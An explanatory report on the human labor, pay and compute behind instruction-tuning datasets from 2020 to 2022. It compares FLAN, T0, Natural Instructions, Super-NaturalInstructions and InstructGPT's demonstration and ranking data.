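# Human labor and cost of building instruction and demonstration datasets, 2020–2022

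## How a language model learns to follow instructions, and what data that takes

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that writing well. A model with only this training is called a base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known base model of the early 2020s, OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters.

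Instruction tuning trains a base model further on examples that pair an instruction with a good answer. Afterwards the model tends to do what a user asks, often even on kinds of tasks the examples did not cover. Between 2020 and 2022 the examples came from three kinds of human work. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from a volunteer project, used human-written templates, which are sentences with blanks that turn the records of an existing dataset into questions and answers. Natural Instructions and its successor Super-NaturalInstructions, which the Allen Institute for AI hosts, use task definitions, the longer guides that tell human workers how to do a job. OpenAI paid contractors to write answers and to rank its models' answers, and used this data to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

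### Continuing a request and answering it

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, illustrates the difference. It shows how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to the same prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned only four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT returned one sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

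Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's behavior in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." On a web page, a request for an explanation suitable for a six-year-old is plausibly part of a list of similar requests, so the most likely next line is another request.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives two more examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. Asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question were on an exam, and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they report that GPT-3 answers the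 code question about half the time. A base model can often do a task, but it does not do so reliably in response to a plain request.

Early users of GPT-3 worked around this by writing the opening of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. In invented examples from the InstructGPT paper's appendix, an InstructGPT user asks for a summary suited to a second-grade student, while a GPT-3 user writes that their second grader asked what a passage means, includes the passage, and then introduces a plain-language version written for the child. Users could also put several solved examples before the new case, which researchers call few-shot prompting; a prompt without solved examples is zero-shot. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out through prompts alone.

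### The parts of a training example

A training example has up to three parts. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), known as the FLAN paper, includes a translation example with all three. The instruction is "Please translate this sentence to French," the input is "The dog runs," and the answer is "Le chien court." The instruction and input together make up the prompt, and training pushes the model to produce the answer.

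The instruction in a training example matters even when the input and answer alone show what to do. Wei and colleagues trained one model on bare inputs and answers, and another on inputs that carried only the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN, which was trained with written instructions, on four groups of tasks kept out of training. Translation examples without instructions make a model better at translation but do not teach it to connect the wording of a request to the task it describes.

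In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, which introduced the Natural Instructions dataset, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish two kinds of model. An ordinary supervised model maps an input to an answer for a task it was trained on. They want a model that maps an instruction and an input to an answer, and they test it on tasks from which it has seen no examples.

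Many real requests do not divide neatly into an instruction and an input. "Write a story about a wise frog" is an instruction with no input. Some prompts contain no explicit instruction, such as two frog stories followed by space for a third, or the unfinished opening of a story. In those cases, OpenAI's contractors had to infer what the user wanted, and they skipped the prompt if they could not tell.

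Instructions also vary in length, and longer ones take more work to write. A template is usually a single sentence. The T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), gives one for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" Software fills the blanks from each record and turns the record's numerical label into yes, maybe or no. SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, holds 570,000 sentence pairs, so one template can yield that many examples. In *PromptSource*, Bach and colleagues (2022), who built the tool volunteers used to write T0's templates, accordingly compare the job to programming more than to ordinary data annotation.

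In Natural Instructions, each task definition comes with things to avoid, good and bad examples, and reasons why each example is good or bad. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) report average instruction lengths of 8.2 words in FLAN, 24.8 in the pool of templates behind T0, 56.6 in Super-NaturalInstructions and 134.4 in Natural Instructions.

### Who wrote what

The table below includes two kinds of paid worker. Crowdworkers do small tasks on an open platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and earn a fee for each. Contractors, whom OpenAI's papers call labelers, pass a screening and work on one project for longer. The customers in the table are users of OpenAI's API, through which outside developers reach its models. OpenAI kept only the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. OpenAI's data does not separate instruction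 from input, so its rows have one entry for both.

| Dataset | Instruction | Input | Answer | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | The researchers, who wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets | Makers of the existing datasets, crowdworkers among them | The same makers | Wei and colleagues |
| T0 | 36 volunteers from 24 institutions | Makers of the existing datasets, crowdworkers among them | The same makers | Sanh and colleagues |
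| Natural Instructions | Researchers who had once written guides for crowdworkers; the authors edited the guides | Crowdworkers, during the original projects, and the source texts they worked from | Crowdworkers, during the original projects | Mishra and colleagues |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 88 volunteers and students, who reused the original guides where they could | Makers of existing datasets, crowdworkers, and contributors for some simple artificial tasks | The same people | Wang and colleagues |
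| InstructGPT, demonstrations | Contractors (11,295 prompts) and customers (1,430) | As at left | Contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, rankings | Customers (26,584 prompts) and contractors (6,623) | As at left | The model; contractors then ranked its answers | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | Customers (31,144 prompts) | As at left | The model | Ouyang and colleagues |

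The OpenAI figures cover training prompts only. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used for demonstrations, according to the paper's appendix, although OpenAI's announcement said that labelers gave demonstrations on prompts submitted by customers. In the later stages, customers' prompts made up 80% of the ranking set and all of the reinforcement-learning set. The contractors' 11,295 prompts came from a smaller number of written instructions, because OpenAI generated several prompts from one instruction by varying the solved examples around it.

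### Supervised fine-tuning, rankings and RLHF

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers to prompts. It works the same way as base-model training, except that the text is a prompt followed by a good answer. The model predicts the next piece of the answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make the piece in the example more likely. For FLAN, T0 and the models built on the two Natural Instructions datasets, SFT was the only instruction-tuning step, and the answers already existed. At OpenAI, SFT was the first of three steps, and the answers were demonstrations, which contractors wrote to show what the model should have produced for each prompt.

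Imitation gives the model one acceptable answer per prompt but no information about how its own attempts compare. To collect that information, OpenAI showed a contractor between four and nine of its models' answers to each prompt, and the contractor ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking compares every pair of answers, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six.

OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the answer the contractor preferred in each pair tends to get the higher number. The reward model can then score new answers without a person, though it is an imperfect substitute. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups, and found that the models predicted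 the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time. This was close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, about 73%.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This can push the model toward text that scores well but isn't good, so OpenAI penalized the model for straying too far from its SFT version. It also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-word training, because RLHF alone had lowered the model's results on several academic tests. This step needs only prompts, and nobody writes or ranks answers while it runs. Developers can then collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the last two steps, although most of OpenAI's rankings were of answers from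 SFT models.

### A unit for compute

Besides human work, training takes computer time, which researchers in this period often measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 arithmetic operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Brown and colleagues estimated that training the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, excluding one kind of operation that usually makes up less than a tenth of the total.

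Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of a model the size of GPT-3 took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the version with RLHF took 60. These are about 0.13% and 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Both runs started from a finished GPT-3, so a developer without a large base model would have had to obtain one first.

### Dates, 2020 to 2022

- May 2020: OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper.
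- January 2021: OpenAI puts its first instruction-following model into beta on its API, after supervised fine-tuning on prompts and answers that contractors wrote.
- April 2021: Mishra and colleagues publish Natural Instructions, with 61 tasks.
- September 2021: Wei and colleagues at Google publish FLAN.
- October 2021: Sanh and colleagues publish T0 and release both the models and the templates.
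- January 2022: OpenAI announces InstructGPT, publishes its method and makes the new models the default on its API.
- April 2022: Wang and colleagues publish Super-NaturalInstructions, with 1,616 tasks.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the general public.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when the work happened, especially at OpenAI, where the beta ran for a year before the company fully described how it had made the models. All three of the 2021 academic papers were out by the time it published that description.

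### Four candidate explanations

ChatGPT came out thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, and it is not obvious why it took that long. One possible reason is the cost of human labor. Wei and colleagues converted existing datasets because they thought making a dataset of many tasks from scratch would be "resource-intensive".

Training a model to follow instructions also requires access to realistic prompts. OpenAI had contractors invent its first prompts because people seldom submitted instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, which did not handle them well.

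The shortage may instead have been of ideas. Somebody had to think of training on instructions across many tasks, and OpenAI had until then used its ranking method for narrower jobs such as summarization.

Compute may also matter, because the effect of instruction tuning can depend on model size. Wei and colleagues found that it improved results on unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 billion or more parameters but worsened them for models with 8 billion or fewer. However, Sanh and colleagues, who started from a different kind of base model, saw clear gains at 11 billion.

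## Templates written over existing academic datasets

FLAN and T0 reused the answers in public datasets, so nobody had to write new ones. T0 came from BigScience, a year-long open project on large language models that Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face started.

### Choosing the datasets

Wei and colleagues took FLAN's 62 datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a public library, and sorted them into twelve clusters of similar tasks, such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). For T0, Sanh and colleagues started from datasets used in several earlier papers and dropped those that were not in English or needed specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. By coincidence, this also left 62 datasets and twelve kinds of task. They kept data from forums and social media out of training because of its potentially harmful content. One dataset they excluded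 was Sentiment140, a set of labeled tweets that FLAN includes.

Neither group trained a model on all 62 datasets, because both wanted to test on kinds of task the model had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out. Sanh and colleagues trained one main model on 39 datasets and left out four kinds of task: natural language inference, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and telling apart the senses of a word. They also trained two other versions, T0+ and T0++, on 49 and 55 datasets.

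Deciding what counts as an unseen task takes judgment. When Wei and colleagues tested on language inference, they also removed paraphrase detection from training, since paraphrases follow from each other. Sanh and colleagues left it in, arguing that inference runs in one direction only and citing earlier evidence that a model did worse on one inference dataset after first training on a paraphrase dataset.

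### Writing the templates

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, 620 in all. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For instance, a dataset of movie reviews labeled positive or negative also yielded requests to write a review. They wrote separate templates for datasets in the same cluster because small details differ, such as whether a review is of a movie or of a business on Yelp. Nine people wrote the paper, and its contributions statement credits four of them with implementing the tasks.

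BigScience put out an open call instead. Its volunteers worked in PromptSource, and the project held a hackathon to cover as many English datasets as possible. In *PromptSource*, Bach and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The author reads the dataset's description and browses its records.
2. The author drafts a template and sees at once how it looks when filled from a real record.
3. The author documents it, noting the valid answers, suitable scoring methods, and whether the template keeps the dataset's original task.
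4. The author writes more versions, varying the wording and sometimes the task.
5. Automatic tests run on the draft, and other contributors review it before it joins the shared collection.

The reviewers could not use the usual check for annotation work, how often two people give the same label, because the project wanted people to write different templates. Over a few rounds, the group settled on written guidelines. Each template had to be in natural language and make the task clear to an adult without special training. The guidelines encouraged five to ten or more templates per dataset.

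By January 2022, almost 50 people from more than 25 institutions in ten countries had contributed 2,052 templates for 170 datasets, a little over 40 templates per person. Sanh and colleagues report 36 contributors, 2,073 templates and 177 datasets, presumably because they counted at a different time.

Volunteers who prepared at least three datasets that passed review earned authorship of the T0 paper. None of the three papers states how many hours writing the templates took. The closest figure is the one-year length of BigScience, which also included a great deal of other work.

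| | FLAN | T0 | PromptSource collection, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 62 | 62, of which 39 trained the main model | 170 |
| Templates | 620 | About 313 for the 39 training datasets (8.03 each) | 2,052 |
| Training examples | No total published; at most 1.86 million records | No total published | Not a training set in itself |
| People | Nine authors | 36 contributors | Almost 50 contributors |

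### One record, two templates

Both projects used RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a small dataset for natural language inference. One record consists of the premise "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet," the hypothesis "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq," and the label 1, which means that the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

The table below passes this record through one of T0's templates and through the wording that Wei and colleagues show for another RTE record.

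| | T0 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Suppose {premise} Can we infer that "{hypothesis}"? Yes or no? | {premise} Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "{hypothesis}"? (A list of the allowed answers follows.) |
| Filled prompt | Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? (Allowed answers: yes, no.) |
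| Answer | No | no |

The word that stands for a label varies with the template. Another of T0's RTE templates ends with "True or False?", which turns the same label 1 into "False". The T0 team used these templates only for testing because it had held language inference out of training. FLAN models were trained on RTE when they were being tested on an unrelated kind of task.

The software fills in blanks without checking whether the result makes sense, so some prompts are clumsy. One FLAN template for yes-or-no questions produced "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship if my grandfather was canadian?" Errors in the records would also end up in the prompts. Wei and colleagues print a translation record that pairs an English sentence about the town of Nordenham with a German sentence about a height difference at Loyermoor. It isn't clear whether the mismatch is in the dataset or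 only in the printed table, but a template author who looks at a handful of records out of thousands would be unlikely to catch such an error.

### From sentences to millions of examples

Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 records from any one dataset for FLAN, so that large ones such as SNLI would not dominate. At that limit, the 62 datasets would supply 1.86 million records. The true total is lower because some datasets are tiny. One has 200 training records and another has 350.

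The training-set sizes given for fifteen of the datasets add up to about 292,000 records. Ten written templates per dataset, or 150 in total, can turn those records into 2.9 million different pairs of prompt and answer. FLAN's software picked a template at random each time it formatted a record, so it did not use every combination.

The T0 team also had to balance its training datasets, which differed in size by a factor of about a hundred. To keep the largest datasets from crowding out the small ones, it set sampling weights as if any dataset with more than 500,000 examples had only 500,000 divided by its number of templates.

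Training FLAN took only about 60 hours on a machine with 128 Google-designed processor cores and covered roughly 246 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One T0 training run took 27 hours on a larger machine of the same type. Sanh and colleagues expected that dozens of organizations could repeat their work, with money as the main barrier.

These millions of examples hold much less information than one would expect from their number. Ten versions of the RTE record above contain only one human judgment about one pair of headlines.

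### The labor already paid for

People had written or labeled nearly everything that fills the templates' blanks, usually years earlier and for other purposes. Some were not annotators, such as the trivia enthusiasts who wrote the questions in one dataset, the customers who wrote the reviews in others, and the journalists who wrote the news stories and summaries. Crowdworkers produced much of the rest. They wrote the sentence pairs in SNLI and, over three rounds, wrote examples intended to fool a model for ANLI, a harder inference dataset in both collections.

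Pay or budget figures are available for some of these datasets. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 100,000 questions, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers $9 an hour and asked them to spend four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions with answers. That is 60 cents a paragraph, or 12 cents a question for a worker who wrote all five in the time allowed. DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, cost more per question. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) report a budget of $60,000 on Amazon Mechanical Turk for about 96,000 questions, including checks on the answers, or about 62 cents each.

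Both datasets went into FLAN, and a version of SQuAD went into T0+. Neither figure includes the time researchers spent designing the tasks and writing the guides for workers. The FLAN and T0 teams paid for none of this work, so their own labor is a poor guide to what it would cost to produce the data again.

### More datasets or more templates

The method worked on academic benchmarks. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples. T0, about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, matched or beat it on 9 of 11. Both teams then examined which part of the data had produced the gain. The answer matters for cost because writing another template takes little time, while creating a new dataset requires a budget like DROP's.

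Wei and colleagues held out language inference, commonsense reasoning and questions answered from memory, and added the other seven task clusters to the training data one at a time. Average results on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not leveled off by the seventh. Training on four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10% on average. Using four or ten templates per dataset instead of one made very little difference with one dataset per cluster, and none with four datasets.

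"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" calls the small effect of templates "striking", since the researchers had written ten per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any single wording. One hypothesis in the paper is that a model this large does not easily overfit to a single task.

Sanh and colleagues found that templates helped. They trained on the same 39 datasets each time, changing only the number of templates, and took the median accuracy across many test wordings for each of the 11 held-out datasets. The averages of their published medians are below.

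| Average templates per training dataset | Mean of the 11 median accuracies |
|---|---|
| 0 (the base model) | 43.2% |
| 1 | 57.3% |
| 5.7 (all templates that keep the original task) | 60.0% |
| 8.03 (also those that change the task) | 62.5% |

The first template adds 14 points, and the next seven or so add about five in total. The two teams therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest, because in both experiments most of the benefit comes from the first template for each dataset. T0's extra templates also made the model somewhat less sensitive to wording. When the average number of templates per dataset rose from 1 to 5.7, the spread in results between test wordings narrowed on 7 of the 11 datasets.

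Sanh and colleagues suggest that their templates helped more than FLAN's because theirs were more varied in length and style. One is written from the viewpoint of a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. The two base models also differed in design and size, so the comparison cannot show whether the variety of the templates was the cause, and Sanh and colleagues left that question for later work.

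Sanh and colleagues write that median accuracy rose on all five language-inference test sets when they went from 39 training datasets (T0) to 49 (T0+), and rose again at 55 (T0++). The full results in their appendix don't support the first increase. T0+ has a lower median than T0 on three of the five test sets, and on RTE it falls from 81.2% to 65.0%. T0++ does beat T0 on all five, by 3.6 to 5.4 points. More datasets seem to help in the end, but the particular datasets matter as well as the number. One of the five test sets also has only 56 examples, so a single answer moves its score by almost two points.

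If the gains come from breadth, the method is limited by the supply of existing datasets, which more template writers cannot increase.

### Where the method breaks

Templates can lengthen a dataset's questions but not its stored answers. Of T0's 39 training datasets, 22 are multiple-choice questions or labeling tasks (sentiment, topic, paraphrase), where the answer is an option or a label. Ten more have short answers. Only seven, for summarization and for turning structured data into text, regularly have answers of a sentence or more. FLAN's mixture includes more writing, with 23 datasets for translation, summarization or turning structured data into text. But both teams cut off answers at 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 words.

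PromptSource's guidelines also required the answer side of a template to contain only the answer, without even a phrase such as "The answer is". This removed pointless variation from training, but it also meant that the model saw many bare answers. T0++ answered "yes" both when asked whether the earth is flat and when asked whether vaccines cause autism. Both answers are wrong, and neither includes reasoning that could help a reader notice the error. Wei and colleagues did get FLAN to write a story about a carrot, by setting a minimum length of 150 tokens and picking the most probable of sixteen attempts.

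Researchers made most of these datasets to compare systems, which is easiest when a program can mark the answers. Sanh and colleagues scored T0 by accuracy on all 11 of its main test datasets. For questions with set options, they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one. This grading is cheap and repeatable, but it cannot measure whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone, so a collection built from these datasets contains few requests of that kind.

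Some of the tasks do not benefit from instructions. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or resolving a pronoun. Wei and colleagues concluded that an instruction is largely redundant when the task is already to continue a text. Similarly, T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the test prompts.

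FLAN also failed at simple requests outside its training tasks. It could not return the second word of a sentence. When Wei and colleagues asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead, perhaps because its training included eight translation datasets. Reversed templates widen the range of tasks a little, for example by turning a sentiment label into a request for a movie review, but the template author can still only ask for something the record already contains.

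## Task definitions from crowdsourcing guides and volunteers

Crowdworkers wrote many of the answers that template writers reuse, and they followed guides in which researchers explained what to write, what to leave out and what a good answer looks like. In *Learning from Task Descriptions*, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers normally discard the guide once the dataset is complete, although it holds everything a person needs to do the task. They wanted a model that could read such a guide and do a task it had never seen. Their project and both Natural Instructions datasets came from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and several universities.

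### Questions written for the purpose

Weller and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write new task descriptions instead of reusing old guides. The workers wrote the descriptions as questions because crowdworkers already had a long record of writing and answering them. Each question was one that someone might ask about any US president, dog breed or US national park, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" A question like this can serve as a task description because it applies to many passages.

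The researchers removed duplicates by hand and kept about 100 questions for each of the three subjects. Other workers then made variations by rewording a question, changing one detail so that its meaning changed (a canyon instead of a waterfall), combining two questions, or expanding one to ask for several linked facts. This brought the total to 1,251 questions.

For each question, the researchers used search engines to find about twenty passages, and three workers answered the question for each passage. The finished dataset, ZEST, has 25,026 answered question-passage pairs. In more than 60% of them, the passage does not contain the answer.

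The annotation cost about $9,000, which is 36 cents per pair, or 12 cents for each worker's answer if all the money went on answering. The hourly wage is unknown because Weller and colleagues do not state it or how long the work took. They first accepted US workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a 99% acceptance rate, then kept only those who did well.

ZEST was hard for the models of the time. The best one, a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model from which T0 also started, reached a score of 90 out of 100 on only 12% of the test questions. One of the authors reached that score on 42% of a sample of 55 questions. But the dataset is narrow, since all its questions ask for facts from a passage. They average about 12 words, so they're closer to templates than to the guides crowdworkers use.

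### Sixty-one tasks from old guides

For Natural Instructions, Mishra and colleagues contacted the creators of nine datasets, most of them for question answering, and obtained the crowdsourcing guides and the workers' raw records. The choice of datasets depended partly on which materials they could obtain. Daniel Khashabi, the second author, had co-authored three of the nine, which supplied 32 of the 61 tasks.

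A crowdsourcing guide usually leads the worker through several steps. Mishra and colleagues made each step a separate task, leaving out any that involved a model. They got seven tasks from the guide for QASC, a dataset of questions that require combining two facts, including finding a related fact, merging two facts into one, writing a question, answering it and writing wrong answers. Finished datasets often leave out such intermediate steps, so templates applied to those datasets can't turn the steps into tasks.

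The 61 tasks fall into six categories:

- answering questions (16 tasks)
- writing questions (13)
- classification (12)
- making a small change to a text (10)
- writing wrong answers on purpose (8)
- verification (2)

Together they have 193,000 examples, with a limit of 6,500 per task.

The original guides varied widely. QASC's had no negative examples, while the guide for Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, explained every example. To make them consistent, Mishra and colleagues created a schema, a fixed list of fields to fill in for every task. One author transferred the content and another checked it. They corrected typos and unclear wording. They also cut repetition, which helps people but takes up space in a model's limited input. Where they could, they added negative examples until each task had at least two, and they wrote the missing explanations.

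An annotator then reviewed each task with the creators of the original dataset, over three rounds on average. Finally, independent annotators completed 240 examples from 12 tasks and got more than 96% right.

### One task in the schema

MC-TACO is a dataset about time, including how long events last and how often they happen. The table below shows how one step of its guide, writing a question about duration, fits the schema.

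| Field | Purpose | Content for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the task and the skill | Writing questions that need common sense about "event duration" |
| Definition | Gives the main instruction | Write a question about how long an event typically lasts, based on a sentence. Brushing teeth, for instance, takes a few minutes. |
| Emphasis and caution | Repeats what the guide had highlighted | The question may have more than one correct answer. |
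| Things to avoid | Rules out bad answers | Questions whose answer is stated in the sentence |
| Positive example, with reason | Shows a good answer | "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired." → "How long did Jack play basketball?" This asks about the duration of an event. |
| Negative example, with reason | Shows a bad answer | "He spent two hours on his homework." → "How long did he do his homework?" The sentence already gives the answer. |
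| Suggestion | Explains how to repair the bad answer | Empty for this task |
| Prompt | Gives a one-sentence command just before the input | Ask a question on "event duration" based on the sentence. |

The training and test examples come from the raw MC-TACO records. In one, a crowdworker received the sentence "Still, Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again" and wrote "How long had they known each other?" The sentence becomes the input, and the worker's question becomes the expected output. In one PromptSource template for the same dataset, the model instead receives a sentence, a question and an answer, and must judge whether the answer is plausible.

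MC-TACO supplied 19 of the 61 tasks. For each of the five aspects of time it covers, there is one task for writing a question, one for answering it and one for writing a wrong answer. These 15 tasks count separately, but many differ mainly in which aspect they cover, such as duration or frequency.

### Hours per task

Mishra and colleagues estimated how long each step took for a single task.

| Step | Estimated time per task |
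|---|---|
| Find a crowdsourced dataset and contact its authors | 20–30 minutes |
| Read the guide and understand the task | 10–15 minutes |
| Copy content from the guide into the schema | 30–45 minutes |
| Clarify the instructions, cut repetition, correct errors | 2–3 hours |
| Write missing negative examples and explanations | 1–2 hours |
| Extract the inputs and answers from the raw records | 0.5–24 hours |
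| Inspect the finished data | 0.25–2 hours |
| Total, as published | 6–34 hours |

The rows actually add up to between 4.75 and 32.5 hours, and a footnote in the same paper gives a range of 5 to 34. The difference is too small to matter much, but it shows these are rough estimates, not records of time worked.

Extraction, which Mishra and colleagues call the main bottleneck, is programming work. Each dataset had its own format for workers' answers, and the intermediate steps were often the hardest to recover. Extraction took 24 of the 32.5 hours in the worst case and half an hour in the best case. The two text-editing steps varied less, taking three to five hours.

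Much of the extracted data may have been unnecessary. Wang and colleagues later varied the number of training examples per task and found that results stopped improving at 64, few enough for a person to copy by hand from a badly organized file.

### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a program can't grade answers by exact match. Mishra and colleagues therefore used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order.

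The program finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. If that series has *L* words, the model's answer has *m* words and the reference has *n*, the usual form of the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). Researchers often multiply it by 100, so an identical answer scores 100 and one with no words in common scores 0.

Suppose a model writes "How long will they be married?" for the sentence about Preetam and Nandini, and the reference is "How long had they known each other?" The two questions share the words "how", "long" and "they", so the score is 6/13, or 46. The nonsensical "How long had they known each brother?" shares six words with the reference and scores 86. If the reference is a one-word label and the model also answers in one word, the score is either 100 or 0.

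ROUGE-L is more reliable for comparing models over many tasks. Wang and colleagues compared several models by ROUGE-L and by how often crowdworkers rated an answer at least as good as the reference, and the correlation was 0.998. They also warn that copying the input can earn a high score when the task is to rewrite or correct a text. On their English test tasks, a program that repeated the answer from one of the solved examples scored 28.5, so a model can score around 30 with very little understanding.

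### What the instructions added

Mishra and colleagues tested whether instructions help with new tasks by training BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. They trained it on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12, two from each category. It scored 32 with full instructions and 13 without any. Separate BART models trained on each task's own examples averaged 66, which the researchers treat as a loose upper limit.

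The model without instructions was at a large disadvantage because an input alone often does not show what the task is. For example, the same passage and question could be the input for answering the question, labeling the type of answer or writing a wrong answer. The model scored 0 on classification. A model given a one-sentence command, about as much as a template provides, is a fairer baseline.

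| Instruction text given to BART with each input | ROUGE-L on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| One-sentence command | 20 |
| Command and positive examples | 23 |
| Command and things to avoid | 25 |
| Command and emphasis | 26 |
| Command and definition | 30 |
| All fields used in the test | 32 |
| Command, definition and positive examples | 33 |
| All fields except negative examples | 35 |

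The command accounts for 7 of the 19 points gained, and the longer material for the other 12. Adding the definition alone raised the score from 20 to 30, so the text researchers had written to explain the job to workers also helped the model. Negative examples took time to write but made the result slightly worse. Wang and colleagues later found that negative examples made almost no difference to a larger model and that explanations slightly lowered its score.

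Different instruction fields helped with different tasks. The definition raised classification scores from 7 to 50, positive examples raised question writing from 27 to 53, and the list of things to avoid raised small text changes from 34 to 58. No field helped much with verification, where scores stayed below 10. Mishra and colleagues suggest that verification tasks are harder and unlike the others. The test design may also have contributed, because the only two verification tasks were both in the test set, which left none for training.

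Instructions also helped when the researchers held out more closely related tasks. With all the question-writing tasks removed from training, BART scored 17 on them with instructions and 6 without. With all the QASC tasks removed, it scored 51 on them with instructions and 37 without.

The researchers trained BART on randomly chosen sets of tasks, varying the number of tasks in each set, and tested it on six others. They averaged the scores from five sets of each size. The score rose with the number of training tasks when the model had instructions, but showed no clear improvement without them. This result was the main reason to build a larger collection.

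Even with instructions, BART made many basic mistakes. The most common fault in its QASC questions was that they were vague or made no sense. Given a fact about using graduations to measure the volume of substances, it wrote "How many substances are there in volume?"

### The GPT-3 comparison

Mishra and colleagues also report that BART beat GPT-3, by 32 to 24, despite being smaller. They described GPT-3 as a model without fine-tuning, but they ran it through an OpenAI engine called "davinci-instruct", a name that matches the instruction-following models in OpenAI's 2021 beta. If the engine was one of these, the baseline had already received instruction tuning, which weakens the comparison. In a separate test with the same Quoref instructions, a model they list as GPT3-Instruct scored 47 and one they list as GPT3 scored 13.

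The lead also depended on the negative examples. Without them, GPT-3 rose from 24 to 44 and BART only from 32 to 35, which put GPT-3 nine points ahead. The researchers also kept the engine's default limit of 16 tokens, which cuts off an answer after about a dozen words. Some of the tasks that require small changes to a text call for at least 15.

Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the first step of four datasets, using the original guides and then their edited versions without negative examples. Scores ranged from 3.7 to 12.5 with the original guides and from 17.7 to 51.3 with the edited ones. The originals averaged 2,500 tokens and the edited versions 950. The hours spent shortening and dividing the guides therefore seem to have improved the scores, although the test doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of work.

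GPT3-Instruct scored slightly higher with the paper's longer instructions than with PromptSource templates, at 47 versus 43 on Quoref and 10 versus 6 on DROP. The comparison covered only these two datasets.

### From 61 tasks to 1,616

The project opened a public repository in June 2021 with the original 61 tasks, according to a later copy of its project page indexed as Ecosyste.ms' *Expanding natural instructions*. It issued a general call for contributions in September, and AI2 (2021) used its newsletter that month to invite readers to help build the benchmark "and maybe even be a co-author on the resulting publication". Contributors had submitted more than 1,500 tasks by about the target date of October 15. Cleaning the data and writing the paper took until April 2022.

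Some of the 88 contributors responded to the call, and others were students in a natural language processing course at Arizona State University who contributed as part of a class project. The new tasks average about 18 per contributor.

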